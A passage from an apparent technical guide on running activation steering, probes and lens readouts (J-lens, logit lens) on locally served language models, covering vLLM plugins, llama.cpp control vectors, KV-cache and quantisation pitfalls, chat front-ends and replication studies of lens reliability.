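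The second problem should be smaller in version 1, released in November 2026. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *vLLM Hook v1* that the plugin now reserves fixed areas of memory for each layer and puts the copying or steering into the CUDA graph. They say the remaining overhead is small but give no figure, so it isn't clear how well the new version handles copying every layer. They advise users to hook as few values as possible.

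vLLM also has a way of its own to export hidden states, which uses the machinery for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead. IBM's *vLLM.hook* documentation points out that this requires loading the draft model, which leaves less memory for the KV cache. A contributor has also adapted the plugin to Apple computers, which matters for home users because many of them run large models on Macs.

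### EasySteer and the speed-ups for a single user

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. When vLLM loads a model, EasySteer identifies the layers by name and puts a wrapper around each one, so it doesn't need separate code for every model family. The wrapper can apply several vectors at once, or apply them only at chosen tokens or stages of generation.

They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compare it with pyreft and repeng, two steering libraries built on Transformers. Every program added a vector of zeros at all 28 layers, so the steering code ran without changing the length of the answers. The table gives tokens per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

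| Program | One request at a time | Many requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 67.8 | 7,563 |
| EasySteer | 56.8 | 7,074 |
| repeng | 34.7 | 317 |
| pyreft | 27.9 | 653 |

The paper's headline speed-ups of 10.8 and 22.3 times come from the right-hand column. In a single conversation, EasySteer was only 1.6 times as fast as repeng and twice as fast as pyreft, and the relative overhead of steering was higher, at 16 per cent compared with 6.5 per cent. The vLLM-Lens figures come from a run of 1,000 prompts, so they probably also overstate the gain for a home user.

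Blum and colleagues found that EasySteer runs simple steering with one vector inside the CUDA graph with little slowdown, but that more complex interventions interrupt the graph and reduce throughput by up to 39 per cent. Their own prototype keeps such interventions inside the graph. For example, it can test the activation at layer 12 and add a vector at layers 15 to 23 only if the test succeeds. To select the right conversations, it stores one bit for each pair of request and tool at a fixed place in memory, and each tool reads its bits at every step. Across four models and nine tools of this kind, throughput fell by 1.8 per cent on average.

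Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) added more overhead. An SAE at one layer lengthened the average wait between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1 per cent, and SAEs at five layers by 13.5 to 42.8 per cent. Part of the overhead came from memory, since five SAEs for a 70-billion-parameter model took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four cards. That leaves less memory for simultaneous requests on a busy server or for a long conversation at home.

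### Control vectors in llama.cpp

llama.cpp doesn't use PyTorch, so Python hooks can't be attached to it. Instead, its developers built steering into the engine. A control vector is a file in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp also uses for models, with a separate direction for each layer. The engine adds these directions to the residual stream as part of its normal computation.

The *cvector-generator* program in llama.cpp makes such a file from contrasting prompts, such as instructions to act like an extremely happy person and an extremely sad one. By default it uses the principal component of the differences, but an option switches to the difference of means. With the principal component, the user has to test the sign.

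The user then applies the file when starting the server. The August 2026 manual, Debian's *llama-server*, lists three flags:

- `--control-vector happy.gguf` adds the vector at its original strength.
- `--control-vector-scaled happy.gguf:0.8` multiplies it by 0.8 first.
- `--control-vector-layer-range 10 31` restricts it to layers 10 to 31, including both ends.

Older guides use a space instead of a colon before the strength, so a command copied from one may need changing. The generator's documentation recommends layers above 10, and its example uses the range shown here, which covers 22 layers. The engine adds a vector at each layer in the range. If all 22 vectors had length 1 and pointed the same way, a strength of 0.8 would add a total of 17.6 in that direction by layer 31. A strength that works in llama.cpp is therefore a poor guide to the strength to use in a program that steers at a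 single layer.

Because the vector is a start-up setting, it applies to every conversation on the server, and changing it means restarting the server and reloading the model. One user who steered the style of creative writing had built a page with sliders for properties such as ornate or simple language, but every movement of a slider restarted the server. In December 2024, this user asked in llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2024) for a route through which a program could change the strengths while the server runs. llama.cpp already had one for LoRA, a common kind of adapter.

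The request was still open in May 2026. The August manual mentions the route for LoRA adapters but no similar one for control vectors, though it doesn't list every route. Someone who only wants two settings, such as plain and ornate, can run a server for each on different ports if both fit in memory.

Control vectors also work only for model families whose code in llama.cpp adds the vector to the activations. Command R and Qwen2 once lacked this step, but the developers later fixed this for all models. The server has no flag for reading activations. The program that generates control vectors does read them, but it is separate and runs before the chat, so a user who wants to monitor activations live has to modify llama.cpp or choose another server.

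### DwarfStar

DwarfStar takes this approach further, since antirez wrote the engine for only a few models. Its documentation suggests using the engine's single-direction steering to make the model more or less verbose, or to stop a car rental company's chatbot from answering programming questions.

A narrow engine can run a very large model on a home machine. A MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip and 128 gigabytes of memory ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed mostly to two bits per parameter, at 39 tokens a second with a short context and 28 with a context of about 65,000 tokens. These speeds are for ordinary generation, without steering.

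The disadvantage is that each feature has to be implemented separately for each model. DwarfStar has since added support for GLM 5.2, another large open model, but steering doesn't work with it yet. antirez encourages users to have a coding agent adapt the engine to their needs. A user could have the agent add an activation monitor, but would have to check that the agent's code copies the right values.

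### Servers built on Transformers

The chat servers drowse.ai (formerly saklas) and miLLM are built on Hugging Face Transformers, where a model's layers are ordinary PyTorch modules, so hooks work as they do in a notebook. For example, a developer can use three hooks to attach a probe at layer 20, a steering vector at layer 30 and a lens at layer 40. The steering strength is a number in a running Python program, so the user can change it between messages without a restart. New kinds of intervention are also easier to try on these servers than in a vLLM plugin, because the developer doesn't have to fit them into a recorded graph.

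A hook still receives whatever the model is processing, so such a server needs the same kind of bookkeeping as vLLM-Lens if it batches several conversations. Processing one request at a time avoids the problem. This would be a poor choice for a company with hundreds of users, but it has little downside for a home user. In EasySteer's test, the Transformers libraries generated 28 to 35 tokens a second in a single conversation, which is faster than most people read. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one would be slower.

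Transformers can also be used with models that need several cards. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) combines it with DeepSpeed, a library that splits models across cards. The system offers steering and a logit lens over all layers. To save memory, it stores only the activations during generation and applies the unembedding to all of them afterwards. The activations for 1,500 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, with 8,192 numbers per token at each of 80 layers, take about 2 gigabytes, far less than storing a score for every vocabulary token at every layer. The drawback is that the word lists appear only once the answer is complete.

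The paper reports up to 7 times less activation memory and up to 41 times the throughput of an earlier logit lens program. That program was a weak baseline, because it ran the model again for each layer and produced only 0.6 tokens a second. The abstract gives 20 to 100 tokens a second, but the tables show 17 to 29. One caption still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results, and another table reports steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. Delaying the unembedding is a sound idea, but these numbers aren't reliable evidence of its speed.

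### How cached tokens keep the old steering

With any of these routes, steering can make it unsafe to reuse the KV cache, because the same tokens no longer always produce the same keys and values.

vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. As *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) describes, it reuses a block when a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and all the tokens before them, matches that of a cached block. If the fingerprint covers only the tokens, it is the same with and without steering.

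Suppose a user makes a conversation more cheerful by adding a steering vector after layer 30 of Qwen3.8-27B, then switches the steering off when the conversation is 200 tokens long. At the next message, the server reuses 12 full blocks from its cache, which cover 192 tokens, and computes only the remaining 8 tokens and the new message. The cached entries for layers 1 to 30 are correct because the vector was added after those layers, but the entries for later layers still come from steered activations.

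If steering changed the cached value of token i from vᵢ to vᵢ + Δᵢ, and an attention head at the new token gives it the weight aᵢ, the head returns

Σ aᵢ(vᵢ + Δᵢ) = Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ aᵢΔᵢ

The second sum is left over from the old steering. If 80 per cent of the head's attention weight is on cached tokens and steering shifted each of their values by the same Δ, the output is still shifted by 0.8Δ after steering is turned off. Changed keys can also alter the weights. In the model's linear attention layers, the state combines all earlier tokens, so the server can't remove just the steered ones and has to restart from a state saved before the steering began.

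When a user switches steering on partway through a conversation, the earlier tokens keep their cache entries computed without steering, so the effect may be weaker than if the conversation had been steered from the start. A user who tries strengths of 0, 4 and 8 on the same prompt could unknowingly compare three mixtures of old and new settings. On a shared server, two people whose chats begin with the same system prompt could share its cached blocks, so one person's steering could affect the other's replies. Blum and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system, which can't yet use different tools for requests that share a cached prefix.

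Steering only while the model writes its reply reduces the problem, because the model then processes the user's first message normally. But the steered reply stays in the cache and the history.

Restarting llama.cpp to change a control vector clears the cache in memory, but the server can also save a conversation's cache to disk, and restoring that file after a restart could bring the old steering back. DwarfStar also keeps conversations across restarts, and it finds a saved cache by the text of the prompt. The documented file header has fields for the token count, the save time and the model's compression, but none for steering. Unless the program checks for steering elsewhere, it could load a cache made with cheerful steering into an unsteered session. antirez advises users to stop the server and delete the cache directory if the model's behaviour looks suspicious.

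The best solution would be to include the steering setting in the fingerprint, so that cheerful and neutral entries never match. Until a server does this, users can turn off prompt caching whenever they compare settings, using `--no-cache-prompt` in llama.cpp. The server then processes every token again, which gives a reading tool activations for the whole conversation but delays each reply. At 600 tokens a second, roughly what DwarfStar reached on the MacBook, processing a history of 9,000 tokens takes 15 seconds.

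### What quantisation changes

Most home users run quantised models, whose weights are rounded to about four bits each instead of sixteen. The server usually converts the weights as it multiplies by them and keeps the residual stream h in a more precise format, so hooks and control vectors still work. Steering vectors don't have to be rounded to four bits either.

Quantization changes the model's activations because each rounded matrix produces a slightly different output, and these differences add up over the layers. A probe, lens or steering vector made from the full-precision model is therefore applied to activations that differ from those it was made from. It is safest to make a steering vector with the same model file that will run in the chat. llama.cpp's generator supports this, and its example uses a four-bit version of Llama 3. This is harder for a J-lens, which requires backward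 passes and so is usually made from the full-precision model. Before relying on the lens, a user can run a few dozen prompts through both versions of the model and compare the readouts.

The size of the difference probably depends on which weights were compressed. To preserve quality, antirez quantises only the experts in DwarfStar's two-bit files. These are the parts of the feed-forward blocks that the model switches between from token to token, and they make up most of its size. With another of its files, DwarfStar also rounds the activations that enter the experts, to eight bits on most Nvidia cards and to four on the newest ones when it processes tokens in batches. That rounding could remove part of a weak steering vector from the experts' input, although the vector would remain in the residual stream.

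Quantisation is a bigger problem for edited weights. Four-bit quantisation stores each weight as one of 16 values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.075 to 0.075, neighbouring values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.031 is stored as 0.035. An edit that raises the weight to 0.033 has no effect, because 0.033 is also stored as 0.035. Anyone who quantises an edited model should therefore test whether the edit still works.

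The KV cache can be quantised separately from the model's weights. llama.cpp stores it at 16 bits per number by default and offers formats down to about four. Quantising it changes what later tokens retrieve from earlier ones, and so affects later activations even if the weights stay the same. By default, DwarfStar reuses saved caches across its two-bit and four-bit models. The history then comes from one model and the new tokens from another, which makes comparisons between the two less reliable. The `--kv-cache-reject-different-quant` option prevents this reuse.

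Even attaching a reading tool can change the arithmetic slightly. Compiled servers often merge several operations and round only the final result. A hook between those operations forces the server to store an intermediate value, which rounds it. Yu and colleagues found that copying the residual stream left the output identical to the last bit, but copying queries or keys could change it slightly at 16-bit precision.

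### The routes compared

| Route | Reads activations | Changing the steering | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | With each request | About 20% slower when copying one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model |
| vLLM Hook | Hidden states, queries and keys | With each request | First version: 1 to 2% for light use, but several times slower when copying every layer |
| EasySteer | Hidden states | With each request | 16% for one conversation, 6.5% for a full batch |
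| llama.cpp | No server option | Restart | Very little arithmetic; no measurement published with the flags |
| DwarfStar | No documented server option | Built into the engine, for DeepSeek models only | No measurement in its documentation |
| Transformers servers (drowse.ai, miLLM) | Any module's output | While the server runs | Similar libraries ran at about half of vLLM's speed or less for one conversation |

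For one person at home, the choice often depends first on memory, then on speed. If the model fits in memory only as a heavily compressed GGUF file, the choice is llama.cpp, which offers fixed steering and no live readout. If the model fits when loaded in Transformers, that is the easiest way to get both reading and steering, and the loss of speed is usually bearable. The vLLM plugins are better when several people share a server or when someone wants to test a vector on hundreds of prompts.

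## How do readings and controls reach the chat window?

Steering on the server changes which tokens the model generates, but the reply still comes back as text in the standard chat format, so Open WebUI or SillyTavern can display it without modification. Readouts are harder to deliver because that format has no field for extra data about the reply, such as a probe score or a lens's word list. Even if the server sends such data, an ordinary front-end has nowhere to show it.

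### Sending a steering setting

drowse.ai, one of the Transformers servers mentioned above, handles both directions. Its developer renamed it from saklas and archived the old package, though existing users keep their saved vectors. The details below come from versions 2 and 3 of saklas, so names and menus in drowse.ai may differ.

According to saklas' *Activation steering and trait monitoring for HuggingFace transformers*, a client can steer a single reply by adding one field to a request in the OpenAI format:

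```
{
  "model": "google/gemma-4-31b-it",
  "messages": [{"role": "user",
    "content": "Describe a rainy morning in one sentence."}],
  "steering": "0.4 cheerful"
}
```

The number is the steering strength, and "cheerful" is the name of a vector. The same server also accepts the format of Ollama, another popular program for running local models, where the setting goes among the options:

```
{
  "model": "gemma2",
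  "messages": [{"role": "user",
    "content": "Describe a rainy morning in one sentence."}],
  "options": {"steer": "0.3 cheerful - 0.2 formal.casual"}
}
```

The vector `formal.casual` points from casual towards formal, so the minus sign makes the reply more casual. miLLM steers with sparse autoencoder features. Its *OpenAI-Compatible API* describes a similar field, `profile`, whose value is the name of a saved set of feature strengths.

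A script can add these fields easily, but someone typing in a chat window can't. The simplest solution is to set a default when starting the server, for example with `--steer "0.2 cheerful"`, and then connect the front-end as usual. Saklas's developer lists Open WebUI among the programs that work this way without changes. SillyTavern should too, since it can also connect to servers that use the OpenAI format. Front-end features that rely on tool calls, strict JSON output or embeddings won't work, because the server doesn't support them.

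Open WebUI users can also change the setting from inside the front-end by writing a short Python plugin. Open WebUI's *Filter Function* describes plugins whose `inlet` function can modify each request before it goes to the model. A filter could add the steering field there and take the strength from a "valve", Open WebUI's name for a setting that users can adjust. The guide has no steering example, so users would need to check that the extra field reaches the server.

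### Getting a readout back

A server can include readouts in its response, as vLLM-Lens does with copied activations. For a 200-token reply from Qwen3.8-27B, one layer's activations take up about 2 megabytes, while the text takes up about a kilobyte. Sending 26 four-byte probe scores per token would take about 21 kilobytes, so it makes sense for the server to calculate the scores and send only those. But data attached to a finished response arrives too late to colour the words as they appear.

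For a live display, the server can use a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. *LLM Concept Probe Dashboard* (2025) has a simple example. The client sends the message "Tell me about Antarctica" and asks to monitor the probes "cold", "hot" and "outdoors". The server then returns one JSON message per token, containing the token and three numbers for each probe: the raw score, a standardised score z, and a running total called evidence. After t tokens, the evidence is

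Λ = Σz / √t

A small error in z can make this total misleading. If neutral text scores 0.6 too high at every token, the evidence after 400 tokens is 0.6 × 400 / 20 = 12, although nothing relevant has appeared. The dashboard's developers had this problem because the ordinary chats they used as negative examples sometimes mentioned the concepts. They now run each probe on 100 varied conversations and subtract its average score, which was 0.63 for "cold". On the neutral request "Tell me about water", the subtraction reduced false alarms from six to one and the highest total from 104 to 10.

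The stream can go to a different program from the one in which the user is chatting. saklas has a separate one-way stream that sends probe scores during any active generation, so a user could chat in Open WebUI and watch the scores on another page. miLLM is designed for this arrangement. Its introduction suggests connecting Open WebUI to miLLM's chat route, while a web dashboard handles steering and monitoring through the *Management API*.

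Neither Open WebUI nor SillyTavern appears to have an established extension that displays lens readouts in the chat. The nearest equivalent is *llm_steer-oobabooga*, a 2024 extension for another front-end, text-generation-webui. It offers steering but not readouts, and works only with models loaded through Transformers.

Open WebUI has most of the parts such an extension would need. A filter can modify a reply while it streams or after it is complete, so it could add a line such as "top words: rain, grey, umbrella". But if the front-end saves that line as part of the reply, the model will receive it at the next turn, and the readout will influence the conversation it is supposed to describe. It would be safer to keep the readout out of the message text. The front-end can also display interactive charts as cards in the chat, as the add-on *Inline Visualizer* does, but a developer would still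 have to supply the activation data.

### Coloured words, heatmaps and sliders

The dashboard in version 2 of saklas shows the chat on the left and the controls on the right. The user picks a probe, such as `happy.sad`, and each token in the chat turns red or green according to its score. The user can add a second probe as another coloured stripe to see whether the cheerful tokens are also the casual ones. Clicking a token opens a heatmap of its score for every probe at every layer. Version 3 can also colour tokens by how unlikely they were, using only the model's output probabilities.

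Each steering vector has a slider that catches at zero, an on/off switch and a menu that includes ablation. Each probe has a small graph of its recent scores and a strip of coloured cells, one per layer, for the latest token. Having the sliders and graphs together is convenient, but a graph can be a misleading check on a slider. The developer warns that ablating a concept drops its probe score to near zero "by construction" because, as explained earlier, both use the same direction.

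miLLM's *Dashboard & Navigation* describes a more administrative layout, with separate pages for steering, monitoring and saved profiles. Neither steering nor monitoring works until the user has attached an SAE to one of the model's layers. A status card then shows which layer it is and how many features are being steered. A separate page takes more clicks than a slider beside the chat, but the status card is useful for someone who comes back after a week and has forgotten what they left switched on.

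Colouring every word shows where a trait appears in a reply but makes slow changes over a long conversation hard to see. *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) addresses this with two displays beside the chat. A sunburst, a circular chart divided into segments, shows the model's current traits and updates at each turn. Below it, a "drift panel" plots selected traits over the whole conversation. A user could see from the panel that replies had gradually become more formal, even if no single reply looked unusual.

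### Lens interfaces on the web and in the browser

*Jacobian Lens Playground* is a web page that combines a Qwen3.6-27B chat with a J-lens. Users can switch between the J-lens, the logit lens and the difference between the two. They can also add a word's direction at selected layers or swap one word for another.

For free chat, the Playground offers only chat models that have a lens fitted to that exact version. It hides lenses fitted to base models, such as those for Gemma 4, because its developers consider them invalid for the chat versions. This caution is reasonable. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens carried over well from LLaMA to Vicuna, but that result covers a different kind of lens and only one pair of models.

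Neuronpedia covers more models and more tools. In July 2026, it had ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest of which was Llama 70B. Its general steering page lets users set the strength, temperature and random seed. *Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) offers two chats side by side, one with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and one with a version whose activations are capped to keep it behaving like an assistant.

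Both sites run the model on someone else's hardware, so the user's messages leave the home computer. Neuronpedia also saves activations from steering and some searches in its database to show the results again without recomputing them. A local copy is better for private conversations. *jacobian-lens* provides downloadable lenses that work with a local visualizer. Neuronpedia's interface is open source too, and according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, users can connect it to another inference server that follows the same specification. Users can also run the engine behind the site, which is based on vLLM and which Lin (2026) released as open-source software in *Introducing: interp-engine*.

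Hosted tools can also close. In 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire launched a chat interface for Llama 3 8B with SAE steering. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains that, because far too many features are active for anyone to read, the interface ranked them by their estimated effect on the predicted token's score, relative to the average score of all tokens, and showed only the top ones. Each control ran from minus to plus the highest strength observed in the company's sample texts. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated both the interface and the API, so anyone who had built a tool on the API had to find a replacement. A downloaded SAE keeps working after such a closure. Goodfire's SAE for the larger Llama 3.3 70B is still on Neuronpedia, which added steering support for it.

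A web page that runs the model in the browser and also draws the display needs neither the hosted service nor the return channel. *The Jacobian lens*, the tutorial mentioned earlier, does this with Qwen3.5-0.8B. The drowse project has published browser versions of four small chat models with a J-lens, ranging from 0.84 gigabytes for Gemma 3 1B to 2.87 gigabytes for Gemma 3 4B. The two Gemma versions also have an SAE. The files are public, but the app can't install them yet because the project hasn't published the signed catalogue that the app requires. The main limitation is model size, since the largest of these models has about 4 billion parameters.

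### One session from question to comparison

Suppose a user opens the Playground and asks, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" When Neuronpedia's team asked a Qwen model this question in their own interface, the model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the top word in the J-lens readout was "spiders".

In the Playground, the readout is a ranked list of words, each with a blue strip showing the layers where it appears. The list covers only the latest reply, including the template tokens just before it, where the model prepares its first word. It leaves out template markers and blank tokens, which removes much of the clutter of a full grid. But a concept present only while the model processes the user's message won't be in the list. To look for it, the user has to select a cell and inspect the whole conversation.

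If "spiders" appears across several consecutive middle layers, the user can test whether the model relies on it by swapping it for "ants". Each swap field takes one vocabulary token, and many tokens begin with a space, shown as "␣", so the user copies "␣spiders" from the readout instead of typing it. The user then enters "␣ants" in the other field, selects the layers and regenerates the last reply. Sending the question again would leave the first answer in the conversation, where the model could copy it.

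If the swap works, the model should answer six, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If it still answers eight, the swap may have missed the layers where the model uses the concept, or the model may represent the concept along another direction. Garbled text suggests the intervention was too strong. Neuronpedia's team found that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models, and that selecting fewer layers gave the intended result.

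It also helps to regenerate the reply once or twice with the swap off, because random sampling alone can change an answer. This check matters less for a count of legs than for a description of a rainy morning, which will be worded differently almost every time. On Neuronpedia's steering page, using the same seed for both versions removes most of this variation up to the first word that differs. After that, the two replies continue from different text, so later differences may come from that word as much as from the steering.

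### Steered replies stay in the history

Steered replies stay in the prompt after steering is switched off, even if the server clears its KV cache. If those replies are cheerful and full of exclamation marks, the model will probably continue in the same style.

This also affects side-by-side comparisons. saklas can show a steered conversation in one column and an unsteered "shadow" in the other. If the user turns this on partway through a chat, the shadow keeps the earlier steered replies as context and generates new replies only from the latest message onwards. The shadow is therefore different from a conversation that was never steered:

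| Conversation | Earlier replies | Steering for the new reply |
|---|---|---|
| Steered column | Cheerful | On |
| Shadow column | Cheerful | Off |
| New, unsteered chat | Neutral | Off |

The difference between the two columns shows what the vector adds to the new reply, given a cheerful history. The difference between the shadow and the new chat shows how much of the cheerfulness comes from the history. If the history has a strong effect, the two columns may look almost the same, and the user could wrongly conclude that the vector does very little.

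To get a neutral answer, the user can start a new chat or go back to the point before the first steered reply. Version 3 of saklas stores a conversation as a tree, so the user can branch off at that point without losing the steered version.

A chat saved in an ordinary front-end may contain no record that some replies were steered, because the standard format stores only a role and content for each message. saklas returns the steering setting with each result in its Python interface, but anyone using another front-end should write it down, along with the software version. In version 2 of saklas, "0.4 cheerful" adds a vector and rescales the result. Version 3 rotates the activation towards the vector by default, so the same setting may have a different effect.

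### One setting for everyone on a server

A server-wide default applies to every conversation that doesn't choose its own setting. Suppose one person at home starts the server with a vector for very short answers because they use it for programming. Someone else who asks from a tablet for a bedtime story will get a very short one. Their front-end shows the usual model name and nothing about steering, so they will probably blame the model or their prompt. A llama.cpp control vector also applies to every conversation, and individual requests can't turn it off. In miLLM, an Open WebUI user presumably gets whatever is active on the steering page, unless the request names a profile.

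The probe stream in saklas covers any active generation, so a dashboard on a shared session could show scores for another person's reply. This would confuse the viewer and reveal something about the other person's conversation.

By default, saklas accepts connections from other devices on the network and doesn't require a key, and miLLM's chat route doesn't require one either. The saklas developer says the server is meant for trusted networks. Someone who is the only user can limit saklas to their own computer with `--host 127.0.0.1`, and a household that shares the server can require a key with `--api-key`.

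On a shared server, it's better to leave the default model unsteered and apply steering only when a user asks for it. Open WebUI has another kind of plugin, called a pipe, that can appear in the menu as a separate model. A user could write a pipe that adds the steering field and name it "Gemma (short answers)", so that everyone can see which version they are choosing.

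## How far can a lens readout be trusted?

A ranked list of words can include a word that plays no part in the answer, or leave out a concept that the model is using. Researchers have measured omissions far more than irrelevant words, because they can write prompts for which they know what the model has to work out, but nobody has a complete list of what an activation encodes.

### The workspace paper's own tests

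*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, covering multi-step facts, non-English prompts, arithmetic, misspelled words, rhymes, and passages that evoke an unnamed idea. Each prompt needs a concept that appears in neither the text nor the answer, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet. For each prompt, the researchers picked one token position and counted the concept as found if it was among the top k words at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first.

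The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and unnamed ideas, and large for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last overall and detected almost nothing for rhymes and unnamed ideas, where the next token is only a line break or a full stop.

These tests are generous, because the researchers knew which word to look for and could pick the best layer. A user has to notice "Mars" without knowing that it matters. The grid for a 100-token reply from a 64-layer model has 64,000 entries, at ten words per cell. If one entry in 10,000 were a weather word by chance, the grid would contain about six weather words even in a conversation about bookshelves. The score doesn't count these false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues write that the top words at some positions make no sense to them, and that they haven't systematically studied how often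 this happens.

The J-lens did lose one comparison. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they built the lens to show steps on the way to an answer. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also warns against reading a J-lens list as a next-token prediction. This matters when judging the failed replications, because one of them tested the lens on next-token prediction.

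### The replication on Qwen3.6-27B

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its global workspace paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as the author of the commentary that includes a replication on an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes fitting a lens to Qwen3.6-27B with 25 passages, and his team wrote new prompts suited to the model's abilities.

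| Task | Result on Qwen3.6-27B | Nanda's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-English prompts | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps | |
| Misspelled words | Replicated | |
| Unnamed ideas | Low score, which he counts as a success | The prompts accepted only one correct word, and related words ranked much higher than others |
| Multi-step facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step | The questions were too easy |
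| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed | Mistakes by the team, or a weaker model |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold on Qwen. That seems fair for readouts, but calling the result for multi-step facts "replicated" overstates the evidence. On Claude, there was evidence that concept swaps take effect earlier than answer swaps, and this is missing on Qwen. Nanda suspects that pairs such as France and Paris lie so close together in the model that swapping one partly swaps the other.

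The lens may have failed on rhymes because the model doesn't plan them, in which case there was no planned word to find and an empty readout would be correct. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* reports scores near zero on the same kind of task with the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.039 for the J-lens and 0.031 for the logit lens), and says the task is too hard for a model of that size. That explanation is less convincing for the 27-billion-parameter model, which in one of Nanda's own examples follows a line ending in "stays" with one ending in "days". But a model can rhyme without planning, by choosing the word only when it reaches the end of the line, so the failure could still be due to the model, the lens or the prompts.

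Results like these are hard to compare when every team writes its own questions. *WorkspaceBench* provides a common set of 3,356 questions in 27 families for testing how well tools that turn activations into text, including both lenses and verbalizers, recover a model's intermediate steps.

### Why the J-lens failed on GPT-2

The failed replication mentioned earlier used two versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The task was to recover the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the early layers of the small version, the J-lens typically ranked the model's next token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1 and 43.

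The J-lens also lost on this task in Anthropic's tests, so the result doesn't contradict the paper. A second result is harder to dismiss, because the experimenter tested something a J-lens should be good at, which is anticipating the words one to five tokens ahead from layer 9. In the small version, the J-lens trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, meaning that it typically gave those words a probability thousands of times lower.

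The code seems sound. With J set to the identity matrix, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched direct measurements to within one part in a million. Skipping the first 32 positions of each passage when fitting J improved the typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. Using 150 passages instead of 30 hardly helped, and the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

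A separate experiment, *small models have a global workspace*, helps distinguish the effects of the model from those of the fit. It used Anthropic's unmodified code and the same 100 passages for five small models, and tested each on 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate concept. The table counts readable concepts and successful swaps only among the questions the model answered correctly.

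| Model | Correct answers | Concept readable | Swap changed the answer as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 14 | 11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 37 | 26 | 18 |

The lens does find something in GPT-2, where the concept was readable in 13 of 22 cases, but no swap worked, compared with 32 of 73 on the Qwen3 models. The swaps seem to have failed partly because GPT-2 makes little use of the directions that the lens identifies. The post attributes the difference to modern pretraining, since neither size nor chat training explains it. But the training data, architecture and tokenizer all changed between 2019 and 2025, and comparing two model families can't show which change mattered. The counts are also small, and the experiment didn't run the logit lens for comparison, so it gives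 GPT-2 users no reason to prefer the J-lens.

In the failed replication, the J-lens also misleadingly appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers when the experimenter kept only the largest 1 per cent of the numbers in J. Only nine different tokens came top across the 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas. Common tokens get good ranks in almost any text, so a lens can score well by favouring them, whatever the activation. If a word tops the list in a chat but also does so in unrelated conversations, it is weak evidence about that chat.

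### Llama, Qwen and Pythia

In July 2026, the developer of a public lens website reported in *I built a web tool* that the J-lens gave much better readouts than the logit lens on Llama and Qwen models, but brought "basically nothing" on any model from Pythia, an older family of open research models. Size didn't explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave better readouts than a Pythia model with 2.8 billion.

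One commenter suggested that Pythia might store concepts along nearly the same directions at every layer. The J-lens would then have nothing to correct, and the logit lens should already work well on Pythia. But the J-lens would also gain nothing if both lenses worked badly on Pythia, and the post's comparison of gains is consistent with either case. A poor fit is also possible, since the project was two days old and used a small set of test prompts. The result is a reason to test both lenses on a new model family, but it isn't much evidence about why model families differ.

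More careful work also finds differences between model families. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) tested restricting the Jacobian to directions in which activations vary. This improved results on every set of tests for Qwen, made little difference for LLaMA and had mixed results for OLMo. The paper also tested using the exact Jacobian at each activation instead of the average. The exact version also reflects details of the particular context, which the paper describes as noise that probably hurts its performance.

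### Comparing readouts with right and wrong answers

A readout can also be tested against something outside the model, such as whether the model's answer is correct. *U-Space* (2026) did this with three open models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. It used a J-lens to build directions for four kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence, and measured how closely the activation at the end of the model's reasoning matched them. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, so it compared correct and wrong answers of similar length.

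The table shows how well each score separates wrong answers from right ones, as an AUROC in per cent (guessing gives 50). Predictive entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and can be computed without access to activations.

| Model | Lens score alone | Predictive entropy | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.3 | 66.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66.7 | 68.9 | 71.0 |
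| Magistral 1.1 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 68.3 |

The lens score clearly carries information about errors, but on two of the three models it was little or no better than a number computed from the output probabilities. Even with the combined score, a right answer came out as more uncertain than a wrong one about three times in ten. U-Space's developers say it should not replace independent checking where the answer matters.

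### Concepts that are not one token

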